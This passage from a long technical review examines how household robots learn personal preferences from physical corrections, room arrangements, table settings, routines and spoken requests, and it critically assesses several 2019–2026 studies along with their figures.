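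This is because shared features cannot represent every preference. Suppose Ruth wants tall glass and short plastic on the bottom rack, but short glass and tall plastic on top. No weights for material and height can produce this arrangement. The score differences between the racks for the two bottom-rack dishes always add up to the same total as those for the two top-rack dishes, but the arrangement requires one total to be positive and the other negative. A robot could keep a row for each object alongside the shared features, which would let it treat Ruth's wedding crystal as an exception to a rule about glass. Newman tested the two versions only separately.

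### Narrowing down the reason

Pushing a robot's arm is ambiguous in the same way as Ruth moving the mug. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), Ngui, McBeth and Amato point out that a push away from a laptop may also lengthen the path, change the arm's posture and take the arm further from the table's edge. They propose that the person instead move objects in the scene while the robot repeats the same motion, until that motion is acceptable. If Omar moves only the laptop, only the laptop can explain his correction.

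In one simulated test, a cup that the robot did not need to avoid stood next to the laptop. When the corrections changed the robot's path, none of the models learned that the laptop was what mattered, and they all avoided the area where both objects had stood. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, a model that described each object by its position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right area to avoid. Two other models, which had to work out the relations between objects themselves, avoided too wide an area. Ngui and colleagues produced all the corrections themselves, so it is unknown whether people would choose to correct the robot by moving objects. Moving the laptop would also be a lesson for the robot rather than naturalistic behaviour, unless Omar wanted it elsewhere anyway.

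Omar could also tell the robot that he is worried about his laptop. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to turn such remarks into changes to the robot's features. It can add a feature for the laptop, widen an existing one from "laptop" to "electronics", or remove one that is irrelevant. Adding features is not enough when an existing one is too narrow. In simulated tasks, a method that could only add features scored 0.59 in that case, compared with 1.00 when a feature was missing, on a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. If the robot has no feature for the person's reason, a correction can teach it something false. Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, therefore has the robot estimate how well its features explain what the person does.

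### When people step in

The methods so far assume that people correct a robot when it makes a mistake worth correcting. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab the arm to correct it. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the rest. The team also varied whether the arm moved directly to a hole, exaggerated its movement to show which hole it was heading for, or disguised its target.

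People supervising the robots were more likely to withhold needed corrections from the poor robot and to make unneeded corrections to the good one. The team had expected the reverse because it assumed people would trust the good robot too much and the poor one too little. More precise corrections also took more physical effort, which supports the common assumption that people trade precision against effort.

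People may have let the poorly performing robot's mistakes pass for at least two reasons. It needed correcting in 48 of the 64 attempts, which is tiring. It also never improved, because it followed fixed paths, although the researchers had told participants that it was learning. People may have concluded that correcting it was pointless. They might keep correcting a robot for longer if they could see it learning. Until someone tests that, a robot should be cautious about treating a lack of correction as approval, especially when it has been making many mistakes.

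The timing of a correction is also informative. If Ruth lets the arm move for three seconds before she grabs it, she was presumably content with it at first. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned 876 corrections from the same kind of task into comparisons. (They report 120 participants, but the 2025 study they cite for the data reports 60.) For one set of comparisons, they assumed that, at each of 30 points along the way, the corrected motion was better than the planned motion it replaced. For another, they assumed that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person intervened, so each moment was better than the next. They then trained a neural network on these comparisons to score behaviour.

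Wang and Fitzgerald used the scores to infer where the shape should go. They measured error as the divergence between the inferred probabilities and a target centred on the right place, so zero was perfect. Comparing corrected with planned motion point by point gave an error of 0.07, while comparing the two paths as wholes gave 0.70. Comparisons from before the intervention gave 0.16, but they better predicted when people would step in, with an average error of about a second. Using both kinds of comparison together did well at both tasks, but not significantly better than the best single kind at either.

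The error for the point-by-point comparisons rose from 0.07 to 1.57 with a linear score. The update rules above are also linear and may have the same problem, though their features are different and might suit a weighted sum better. The learned scores worked about as well for new participants as for familiar ones. But everyone in the experiment was supposed to match the same colours, so this is little evidence about preferences that differ from person to person. Wang and Fitzgerald also didn't use the scores to control a robot, so it is unknown whether doing so would reduce the need for further corrections.

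### Starting from other people's preferences

A robot that knows nothing about Ruth's preferences will make many mistakes, and if people correct a robot less when it performs poorly, she may not correct all of them. It would help if the robot started with a good guess about what she prefers. Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024) designed a method for this, BLR-HAC (bootstrapped logistic regression for human-agent collaboration), in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*. It became the last of the five contributions of Newman's thesis.

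BLR-HAC has a large model and a small one. The large model is a transformer, a type of neural network that is good at processing sequences. Newman and colleagues trained it on 1,000 simulated preferences, which clustered around four typical ones. It takes in the current state of the task and up to 50 earlier steps, and produces a starting value for every weight in the small model, which is a table $\hat g$ with one weight for each pair of object and location. As the person corrects the robot, the update rule changes the table but not the transformer.

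In the simulation, the person picks an object, the robot places it, and the person corrects the placement if necessary. The next table shows the share of correct placements for new simulated preferences, before any correction changed the weights. Random choice means choosing at random among all the locations.

| Objects and locations | Random choice | Linear model supplies the weights | Transformer chooses the location directly | Transformer supplies the weights (BLR-HAC) |
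|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of each | 20% | 66.5% | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| 10 of each | 10% | 51.8% | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| 25 of each | 4% | 28.9% | 16.0% | 41.2% |

Making the transformer produce a table of weights helped most in the largest setting, but even there the robot would misplace about 15 of 25 dishes if it did not improve during the load. The figures also don't quite measure how well the robot would do with a new person, because the transformer could use the recent history of the same person's choices and corrections.

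Newman and colleagues then trained the methods over 20 rounds of the task, keeping the preference constant. BLR-HAC became about as accurate as a transformer that they retrained between rounds. A small model trained from scratch was still less accurate in the harder settings.

Updating the small model takes two operations per weight, or 1,250 with 25 objects and 25 locations, compared with about 400 million for updating the transformer. Newman and colleagues value this reduction because a robot that stops to compute keeps the person waiting. But modern processors perform billions of operations per second, so even 400 million would barely cause a pause. The reduction would matter more with a much larger model, such as the general-purpose foundation model that Newman suggests using in place of the transformer.

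Newman and colleagues simulated both the people and their preferences, and left studies with real users to future work. They note that the simulated corrections made learning easier because they followed directly from the preference the robot had to learn. Wang and colleagues' participants were less cooperative than these simulated people. The quality of the robot's starting guess also depends on the population it is based on. Someone whose habits resemble none of the four typical preferences would have to correct the robot more often, which Newman acknowledges is a particular concern for assistive robots.

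### When the preference changes

Ruth may one day decide that glass belongs on the top rack after all. The robot then has to unlearn what it knew. Each correction lowers the weight for the rejected location by α and raises the weight for the preferred one by α, so it closes the gap between them by 2α. With one row per object, a gap of size $d$ takes more than

$$\frac{d}{2\alpha}$$

corrections to reverse. If the bottom rack leads by 4 and α is 0.5, Ruth has to move the same dish five times before the robot changes its choice. With α = 5, one correction is enough. But then one careless move on a tired evening is also enough to overturn an old habit.

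Newman tested a sudden change by giving each simulated person a different random preference after ten of the 20 rounds, without telling the robot. Every method lost accuracy, but BLR-HAC lost the least in all three settings. It then kept pace with the retrained transformer in the two smaller settings. In the largest, the transformer recovered faster, and BLR-HAC improved about as quickly as the small model trained from scratch.

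Newman's explanation is that the transformer makes better use of the larger amount of data that builds up with 25 objects. The small model's structure probably contributes too. It has a separate row of 25 weights for each object, and a correction changes only two weights in one row, so the robot has to relearn the new preference dish by dish. A transformer can pick up a pattern that covers many dishes at once. Shared features might give the small model some of the same ability, but Newman did not use them in this experiment.

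The small models also ran with a learning rate of 10, the highest that Newman tried. That rate suits simulated people who never move a dish by mistake, but it would be risky with real people. The change in preferences was also unusual, because real preferences more often change only in part. For example, Ruth might buy sturdier wine glasses and stop washing them by hand, while everything she taught the robot about plates and plastic still holds.

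A robot that adapts to such changes in preference also has to distinguish them from exceptions. When Ruth moves a mug to the top rack, she may have changed her mind about glass, or she may be making room on the bottom rack for a pan. Newman's rule makes the same update in both cases. The robot could learn which it was from her later corrections or from the finished load, which also includes the dishes she never had to move.

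## Learning household preferences from arrangements and routines

A robot that missed everything Ruth did at the sink can still learn about her preferences from the dishwasher. If the plates are in order of size and the crystal is still on the counter, Ruth must have gone to some trouble, and people rarely do that for things they don't care about. The dust on the vase in her hallway is much weaker evidence, because vases get dusty whether or not their owners want them to.

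Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, use reward functions to explain why a state that takes effort to produce is better evidence of a person's preferences than one that takes none. Under most reward functions, a person would rarely produce the effortful state, so observing it is evidence for the few that reward it. A state that needs no effort is consistent with nearly all reward functions, so observing it does little to narrow them down.

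Suppose the vase stands on the shortest path through the hallway, and walking round it takes Ruth one extra step. Each step reduces her utility by 1. Breaking the vase reduces it by either 0 or 5, and the robot considers these equally likely. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, Ruth would walk round the vase 27% of the time if she didn't mind it breaking and 98% of the time if she did. If the vase is intact after one crossing, the robot's belief that she minds rises from 50% to 79%. If it is still intact after five, the belief reaches 99.8%, because someone who didn't mind would be very unlikely to take the longer path five times in a row.

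This only works if the robot knows how the hallway could have changed. It has to know that people break vases by walking into them, that broken vases don't repair themselves, and roughly where Ruth walks. If the vase were in a corner she never passes, it would survive whether or not she minded it breaking, and the robot's belief would stay at 50%.

### Reconstructing the past of a room

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The robot sees only the current state $s_0$ and assumes that a noisily rational person has been acting there for $T$ steps. For any set of reward weights θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts ζ that could have led to what it sees:

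$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\zeta \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\zeta \mid \theta)$$

It then looks for the weights that make this sum largest. For each possible past, it calculates how to change the weights to make that past more likely. It averages these changes, counting more probable pasts more heavily, then adjusts the weights and repeats.

The robot usually also has its own task, such as going to a door. Shah and colleagues added the task's reward to the inferred reward, using a tuned weight to balance the two. They tested the method in small grid worlds against three other robots: one that only followed its instructions, one that avoided changing any feature of the room, and one that avoided changes that would make other states unreachable.

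| Situation | Instructions only | Avoids any change | Keeps states reachable | Infers preferences from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the way | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples in a basket near trees, no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instructions don't mention it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
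| Vase far from where the person walked | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided any change immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays in the same place. The robot that inferred preferences gave no weight to the train's position, since it did not help explain the state of the room. This robot also picked apples without being told to, because someone must have put the two apples in the basket.

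The robot broke the distant vase because the person was unlikely to have walked past it. Surprisingly, the robot avoided breaking the vase when it didn't know where the person had started and treated every position as equally likely, because it then also considered walks that would have led past the vase.

The inference also depends on $T$, the assumed length of the past. If $T$ is too short, the person has had time for only one or two actions, which fit many preferences. If $T$ is too long, an intact vase becomes stronger evidence that the person avoids breaking it, but two apples in a basket begin to suggest indifference to apples, since someone who wanted them would have picked more in that time.

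These experiments are a proof of concept, because the robot knew exactly how its small world worked and the researchers wrote the features by hand. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, 2021) replaced both with learned models and could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. A kitchen is harder because several people may have affected its state. The state of Leo's kitchen, for instance, mainly reflects the effort of whoever helps him. The robot will also fail to infer from an untidy room that the owner would like it tidy.

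### Table settings as examples

A robot can avoid simulating the past if it has several finished arrangements by the same person and a model that can continue the pattern. *DegustaBot* (Newman, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested this with table settings.

In one study, 199 people in the United States each set five tables on a screen, for a total of 995 settings. They chose from pictures of 125 objects, 25 each of plates, forks, knives, spoons and cups. For each setting, they dragged at least three objects onto a picture of an empty table and turned them as they liked. A vision-language model then received up to four of a person's settings, including the order in which the objects were placed, and had to predict another of that person's settings.

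Vision-language models in 2024 were not trained to give exact positions, so one version of DegustaBot put a labelled grid over the table and asked the model which cells each object would cover. It then averaged the centres of those cells over several answers to estimate the object's position. It also numbered each object so that the model could choose a fork, for example, by its number. In a first test on simulated preferences, this version worked best, and GPT-4o did better than Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

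To score the layout, the team first slid and rotated the whole predicted setting to fit the real one as closely as possible, then measured how far apart the matching objects still were:

$$\text{error} = \min_{R,\,g} \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert p_n - R(\hat p_n - g) \rVert^2}$$

Here $p_n$ is the real position of object $n$, $\hat p_n$ is the predicted one, $g$ is the shift and $R$ is the rotation. Say Ruth puts a fork 20 cm to the left of her plate and a knife 20 cm to the right. If the robot puts the fork 6 cm too far from the plate, the error is 2.8 cm, because shifting the whole setting slightly spreads the mistake over all three objects. If it moves everything 10 cm to the left, the error is zero. The error is also zero if the robot swaps the knife and fork, because rotating the setting by half a turn puts them back.

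The grid version gave these results on the real settings. Positions in the prompts were numbers between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the picture's width.

| Earlier settings shown | Exactly the right object | Layout error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 0.173 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 0.109 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.100 |

Picking one of the 25 cups at random would be right 4% of the time. The model did no better than that without examples, and about twice as well with four. Some of the failures may not reflect a weakness in the model, because people may choose different cups for different tables. The layout improved more, mostly because of the first two examples.

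For the thesis, Newman added other versions and several comparisons. The table shows how often each produced a layout within a given error of the real one.

| Source of the layout | Within 0.01 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, repairing the setting after a program had disturbed it | 12% | 79% | 92% |
| A copy of one of the person's earlier settings | 6% | 59% | 75% |
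| Best model, given images with numbered objects | 4% | 48% | 67% |
| Other people, given the same four examples | 1% | 43% | 67% |
| Grid version | 0% | 22% | 67% |
| A setting by the participant whose pictures looked most similar | 0.2% | 5% | 18% |

Newman concludes that the task is hard and that the models do reasonably well, since the best one roughly matched other people. But copying a randomly chosen earlier setting beat both the best model and other people at the middle threshold. This method had an unfair advantage because it used exact recorded positions, which the model had to infer from pictures. Even so, the result suggests that people set tables much the same way each time, so a robot often needs only to repeat an earlier arrangement. Placing an unfamiliar serving dish would be a better test of whether a model has learned the preference, because copying would not help.

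The evidence that pictures matter is also weaker than Newman suggests. The text-only version scored 45% at the middle threshold, and the version with both text and images scored 41%, lower than with either alone. Letting the text-only version place one object at a time raised its score from 44% to 50% on a subset of 445 settings, so how the researchers posed the problem mattered at least as much as whether the model had an image of the table.

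### Whether a small error means an acceptable table

Participants also rated settings, so the error measure can be checked against their opinions. They first rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that their own setting was their preferred one. A program then disturbed the setting, and they rated the result. Newman counted the disturbed setting as acceptable if the rating fell by less than 20 points.

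| Disturbance | Acceptable when error is below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71% | 30% | 17% |
| Structured | 99% | 97% | 97% |

People accepted nearly all the structured changes but rejected most of the random ones, even when the measured error was similar. A slightly crooked fork may annoy someone more than a whole row of cutlery placed a little further out. The error measure doesn't capture this difference, so the best model's 48% is not the share of its tables that people would like. If its mistakes resembled the random changes, people would accept about 30% of that 48%, or 14% of all its tables. If they resembled the structured changes, people would accept 47% of all its tables. Newman didn't measure this share directly by asking participants to rate the model's own tables.

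*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) found a similar gap between scores and opinions for shelves and fridges. The study collected 432 arrangements from 72 online workers and tested how well different methods could put away further objects for the same person. Its own method, which used an older GPT-4 model, combined the person's earlier arrangements with what was already on the shelves. It chose the right place 59% of the time, compared with 44% for a method that used one earlier arrangement and 37% for one that used only the current contents.

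The researchers then asked 108 raters which results perfectly matched the person's preferences. For shelves in a single column, a rival method was slightly less accurate than theirs (50% against 54%), but raters judged its results a perfect match more often (45% against 41%). Raters accepted most differences in placement but objected when an irrelevant object took up an easily reached shelf or a place with a specific purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. Keeping irrelevant objects out of these places should probably take priority over matching the exact position of every item.

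Newman's description of the table settings as naturalistic is generous. Participants built a whole arrangement instead of choosing between two, which is closer to real behaviour than most comparison studies get. But nobody was about to eat, and the researchers had asked people to create their preferred setting, so the behaviour was partly a demonstration. It was also *ex situ*. Most importantly, participants dragged pictures on a screen, which takes almost no effort however heavy the real plate would be. At home, Ruth might leave the good plates in the cupboard because they are heavy, so when she does carry them to the table, the effort is evidence that she wants them there.

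### What newer models can do

The DegustaBot figures are mainly of historical interest, since the models behind them date from 2024. More recent systems build a richer description of the scene before they reason about it. In *OMAR* (2026), a vision-language model labels the objects on a shelf and notes attributes such as contents and packaging. The system locates the objects using several views and depth measurements. A language model then infers how the owner organises the shelf and ranks places for a new object, and a final check rules out places the robot's arm cannot reach. OMAR produced more coherent placements than methods using a single view or geometry alone.

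Most systems that learn preferences from arrangements assume that everything already on the shelf is in the right place and that every new object belongs there. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, drop both assumptions. Their system can leave an object unplaced, and they tested it on scenes with deliberate mistakes. It did better than earlier methods based on language models, both on Ramachandruni and Chernova's arrangements by real people and on a new set of households that a language model had invented. The deliberate mistakes were in the invented households, and real ones may be harder to spot because a mug in the fridge could be an accident or someone's way of chilling a dessert.

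A robot must also act on the preferences it infers. *LIBERO-PeRM* tests this step by telling simulated robots the preference in words. Of the six vision-language-action models compared, the strongest, π0.5, completed 98% of tasks with no preference to follow. With a preference about motion, such as keeping away from the stove, it still completed 98% but scored only 24% for satisfying the preference. With a preference about skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle, it completed every task but scored 25%. The benchmark gives each completed task zero, a quarter, three quarters or full marks, so a robot that earned a quarter mark every time would get these scores.

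After training on demonstrations that followed the preferences, the model's score rose to 82% in familiar layouts, but it was only 28% in a new layout with the same tasks and preferences. Some training methods also helped with preferences that the instructions only implied. For instance, a robot told that a mug has just come out of the microwave should pick it up by the handle. On such prompts, the model scored 43% after training on preference demonstrations alone and 70% when ordinary tasks were mixed in.

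*LIBERO-PeRM* trained a model on one preference alone and on that preference combined with a second. When asked to follow only the second, the model got a satisfaction score of zero. This is the paper's most relevant failure for learning from arrangements, because Ruth's kitchen always displays many preferences at once and a robot that learns from it has to be able to separate them. *LIBERO-PeRM* uses simulated robots and computer-generated demonstrations, and it doesn't test inference from a person's history. But it shows that a robot could infer Ruth's preference correctly and still fail to carry it out after she moves the toaster.

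### Routines and belongings

A single arrangement shows where things are, but not when Ruth will want them. A robot that records where objects are over several weeks can look for patterns in how they move. Combining those records with what Ruth is doing can help it predict which object she will need next.

Suppose the robot notes what Ruth picks up after filling the kettle each morning for three weeks. She takes a mug 15 times and the teapot six times, so the robot predicts the mug with 71% confidence. If it also considers the day of the week, it finds that she took the mug every weekday and the teapot every weekend. It adds one imaginary observation of each object so that a few mornings don't produce complete certainty, which gives the teapot a probability of 7/8, or 88%, next Saturday. If the benefit of a right guess and the harm of a wrong one are the same as for lowering Leo's fork, the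 robot needs to be more than 75% sure before it fetches anything. It would therefore wait if it ignored the day, but fetch the teapot if it knew it was Saturday.

When a robot divides its record of a household into narrower cases, it has fewer observations of each. Three weeks include only three Saturdays, and perhaps none with guests. A routine is also better evidence of what a person will do next than of what they prefer. Ruth may use the chipped mug every morning because it is at the front of the cupboard, and a robot that brings it to her will keep the habit going.

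Some facts about belongings may never show up in a record of positions. A robot can see four cups without knowing which is Ruth's or whether guests may use it. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, use smart glasses to share the wearer's view with a robot. The system goes through these steps:

1. It detects the objects in view and recognises particular ones when they reappear, so that it can tell one cup from another.
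2. It looks up household tasks the robot might later do with such an object, and works out which personal facts would affect them, such as who owns the cup.
3. It removes facts that it already knows.
4. It infers from the video what the wearer is doing, and scores each missing fact from 0 to 2 for its relevance to that activity and from 0 to 2 for its usefulness to the robot.
5. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest result.

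If Ruth is drinking from a cup, asking what she usually drinks from it could score 2 for usefulness and 2 for relevance, which multiply to 4. Asking where she stores it might be just as useful but score only 1 for relevance, which gives 2. The video shows the object and the context, but Ruth still has to supply the personal fact.

Hu and colleagues had 18 people aged 19 to 33 tidy objects in a simulated home. The participants taught the robot in three ways: by deciding for themselves what to tell it, by answering questions afterwards, or by answering questions as they tidied. The table gives average burden ratings from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

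| | Person decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Having to recall what happened | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Interruption | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Overall workload hardly differed, and the differences in interruption were not clearly significant. Eleven of the 18 participants liked questions during the task best. One realised only when asked that the robot needed to know what a laptop was for, which it could not have learned from any amount of tidying. However, the study measured how participants felt about teaching the robot, not whether it later fetched the right cup. The researchers also supplied the objects and asked participants to imagine owning them.

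### One reward for everyone or one for each person

With all of these methods, designers have to decide how much the robot should learn from other people. If it learns a reward function from thousands of households, it has plenty of data, but the function may fit Ruth badly. A function learned only from Ruth fits her in principle, but the robot can base it only on what she has done so far.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let $V_p$ be the variance of a weight between people, and let $V_n$ be the variance of the noise in one observation of a person. If the robot knows the population's average weight exactly and has seen $n$ observations of Ruth, the expected squared errors are

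$$\text{average person: } V_p \qquad \text{Ruth alone: } \frac{V_n}{n} \qquad \text{both combined: } \frac{1}{1/V_p + n/V_n}$$

If one observation is eight times as noisy as people are different, so that $V_p = 1$ and $V_n = 8$, this gives:

| Observations of Ruth | Average person | Ruth alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

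With only two observations, the robot does better by assuming Ruth has average preferences than by relying on her behaviour alone. After eight, the two methods do equally well. Combining them is always best, which supports Newman's approach of starting with other people's preferences and refining the estimate through corrections. But the average can fail to match any household. If half of all households put plastic on the top rack and half on the bottom, the average weight is zero, and the robot will place plastic at random in every kitchen.

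The table settings suggest that people differ a lot. Copying a person's own earlier setting came within 0.05 of the new one 59% of the time, while copying the most similar participant's setting did so only 5% of the time. Part of that gap may arise because Newman measured similarity by general features of the pictures rather than by the layout itself. In Ramachandruni and Chernova's study, the best methods were not trained on other participants. They combined a language model's general knowledge with examples from the one person. The model's knowledge also comes from other people, but from a much larger population than any robotics dataset covers.

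A robot maker could learn a few rewards, each for a group of similar people, rather than one for everyone or one for each person. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) start with a guess at each group's reward and assign every person to the group whose reward best explains their ratings of robot motions. They then update each group's reward using its members' ratings, with a small contribution from everyone else's to keep the rewards for small groups from becoming unreliable, and repeat both steps. In tests with 30 simulated users who each gave 50 or 100 good-or-bad ratings, three or five groups generally served people better than a single reward or one each. This was true for the average user and for the worst-off 30%, and it mostly remained true when the researchers made some of the ratings wrong.

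Kim and colleagues point out that a few policies are also easier to test than thousands, which matters for devices such as medical exoskeletons that need regulatory approval. But the users in their study were programs that rated simulated walking robots on three fixed criteria. Kitchen preferences may not fall into such neat groups. Someone could sort plates like Ruth and cutlery like Omar, and a robot that had to assign that person to one group would get one of the two wrong.

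## Combining behaviour with speech and questions

Suppose Ruth says she wants a sweet, healthy breakfast, then fetches oats and fruit. Her words and actions together nearly identify the dish, though neither does alone. The table shows this for six dishes she might make.

| Dish | Fits her words | Fits her actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit oatmeal | Yes | Yes |
| Fruit parfait with oats | Yes | Yes |
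| Fruit smoothie | Yes | No |
| Fruit crumble | No | Yes |
| Savoury porridge | No | No |
| Vegetable omelette | No | No |

The robot can rule out the crumble from what she said and the smoothie from what she did, which leaves oatmeal and parfait. It could wait until she heats milk or takes out the yoghurt, or ask whether she wants something warm or chilled. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a system called BALI for such cases. The request, the two remaining dishes and the question come from their paper, *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*.

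### From a remark to the robot's next action

With BALI, the person and the robot take turns. After each of the person's actions, the robot goes through these steps:

1. A language model condenses everything the person has said and done into one sentence, so that a single ambiguous action doesn't throw the robot off.
2. The model proposes dishes that fit this sentence and the available ingredients, and a language model scores how well each one fits. Dishes that no longer fit drop off the list, and new ones can join it.
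3. If the robot is uncertain enough, it asks a question and adds the answer to the person's stated preferences.
4. It looks a few steps ahead, alternating its own possible actions with the person's, and scores each action $a$:

$$S(a) = \sum_g w_g F_g(a) + \sum_l w_l F_l(a)$$

5. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total, then starts again after the person's next action.

Here $F_g(a)$ measures how relevant action $a$ is to dish $g$, $F_l(a)$ measures how relevant it is to stated preference $l$, and the designer sets the weights $w$. Fetching a bowl scores well for both oatmeal and parfait, so the robot can do it before it knows which one Ruth wants, just as Leo's robot could move the fork towards all three morsels.

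In step 3, the robot asks if

$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) > C(t)\log n$$

The left side is the entropy of the robot's belief. It is zero when the robot is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ dishes are equally likely. The robot asks when its uncertainty, as a share of this maximum, exceeds the cost of interrupting, $C(t)$, which is highest just after a question and then gradually falls. If oatmeal and parfait are equally likely, the share is 100%, and if the robot gives them 90% and 10%, it is 47%. If $C(t)$ is 0.6, the robot asks in the first case but not in the second. When it asks, it picks the question whose answer should reduce the entropy most.

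BALI's changing list of goals follows GOOD, an earlier system for conversations presented in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024). GOOD keeps each goal as a sentence, such as "I want noodles", and uses Bayes' rule to update the goal's probability based on what the person says. It calculates the likelihood by having a language model play a person with that goal and measuring how probable the remark would be. GOOD also includes a hypothetical person with no specified goal. If the list contains only cocoa and noodles and the person asks for something refreshing, this blank hypothesis explains the remark best, so the model proposes new goals. The robot that misread a reach for the drawer as a reach for the notepad had no such way to detect that its list was incomplete.

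Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on ten shopping requests and five household tasks. It did better than a version without explicit goals and one without probabilities, but language models simulated all the users and scored the results. In a separate test, GOOD's inference method matched a quiz answer to a paraphrase of it 93% of the time with the blank hypothesis on the list, although recognising a paraphrase is easier than inferring a goal from a hint.

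Ghose and colleagues compared the two systems in 967 simulated cooking sessions, in which a program prepared one of 30 recipes that the robot had not been given. The ranges in the table cover a smaller and a larger language model.

| Method | Robot's mistakes per session | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 11.4–13.1 | 45–56% |
| Actions alone | 11.8 | 50% |
| GOOD | 13.4 | 57% |
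| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions | 3.1–4.1 | 75–79% |

Without questions, BALI was hardly better than GOOD at identifying the dish but made far fewer mistakes. Much of that advantage probably comes from planning, since GOOD in this comparison acted on its single most probable goal without looking ahead or considering what the person had already done. When BALI asked questions, about two per session, its guesses also improved. Ghose and colleagues report that, with questions, the last wrong guess came within the first 7% of the session on average. That is hard to reconcile with a top guess that was wrong more than a fifth of the time.

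The simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds. Real people used BALI in only three trials, and the participants were all members of the research group who had not worked on the project. They said each action aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise it, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds to process each step. One participant asked for something healthy and began a salad. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and worked out from the answer that they were making the salad, but it then poured in oil that they did not want.

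### Using behaviour to interpret a vague request

BALI uses words to interpret what someone is doing, whereas *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) uses earlier behaviour to interpret a vague request. Suppose Omar says "help me with the laundry". The robot has observed which tasks he does himself and which he hands over, and a vision-language model has rated each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as bending, grip strength and memory. From this, a simple statistical model estimates how likely he is to want help with a task, given its demands.

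The vision-language model then lists possible laundry tasks and scores how relevant each one is. The robot multiplies relevance by the estimated preference. If Omar usually leaves bending to the robot, picking a sock up off the floor might score 0.7 for relevance and 0.9 for preference, for an overall score of 0.63. Fetching detergent from the worktop might score 0.9 and 0.3, for an overall score of 0.27. The robot therefore offers to pick up the sock.

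Aliasghari and Nejat tested this on videos in which a person asked for help only with reaching up, only with bending down or only with heavy lifting. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the robot's top two suggestions involved the right demand and helped to start the washing machine. Without the preference estimate, neither suggestion involved the right demand in seven of the ten reaching trials and six of the ten lifting trials. The estimate clearly improved the suggestions, but each series of videos followed a single pattern, whereas Omar might hand over one task because it is heavy and another because it is boring. In a second test, with a physical robot at a university reception, members of the research group played all the parts.

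The system also took about a minute on average to make suggestions. A faster setting took 20 to 24 seconds but succeeded in only 25 of the 30 trials. Asking Omar which part of the laundry he means would probably be quicker.

### Robots that explain what they have understood

A robot can also tell people what it has inferred about them, so that they can correct it. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a computer game. A player commands three robot scouts that have to cross an unknown map. The scouts can also save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore or collect resources. The player knows how much each goal matters, but the scouts start by assuming that all four matter equally. The scouts propose moves, the player accepts or rejects each one, and the scouts update their estimate of how much each goal matters.

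The scouts always propose the plan that seems best under their current estimate, even if another would be more informative. Yuan and colleagues chose this so that the player can see from the plan what the scouts have understood. If every proposal leaves out the suspicious devices, a player who cares about them can see what is wrong. The scouts also assume that players choose their feedback partly to teach them.

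The team analysed data from 135 students in three equal groups, after excluding inattentive players and statistical outliers. One group saw only the proposals, another also saw a brief reason for each, and the third saw a full explanation that included what the scouts would give up. The first row of the table shows how well the scouts ranked the player's priorities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order.

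| | Proposals only | Brief reason | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between scouts' estimate and player's priorities | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Scouts' estimate levelled off | 25% of the way through | 25% | 25% |
| Player's picture of that estimate levelled off | No improvement | 75% | 50% |
| Average playing time | 21 minutes | 23 minutes | 32 minutes |

The scouts' estimates settled equally fast in all three groups, but explanations made the feedback more useful, so the estimates ended up closer to the truth. If no priorities are tied, a match of 0.2 means that the scouts put 60% of pairs of goals in the right order, and a match of 0.5 means 75%. Guessing would get 50%. Full explanations gave players a better picture of what the scouts had inferred, but the scouts did not learn significantly more from them than from brief ones. Full explanations also added about ten minutes, so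 a brief explanation seems the better choice if the aim is for the robot to learn.

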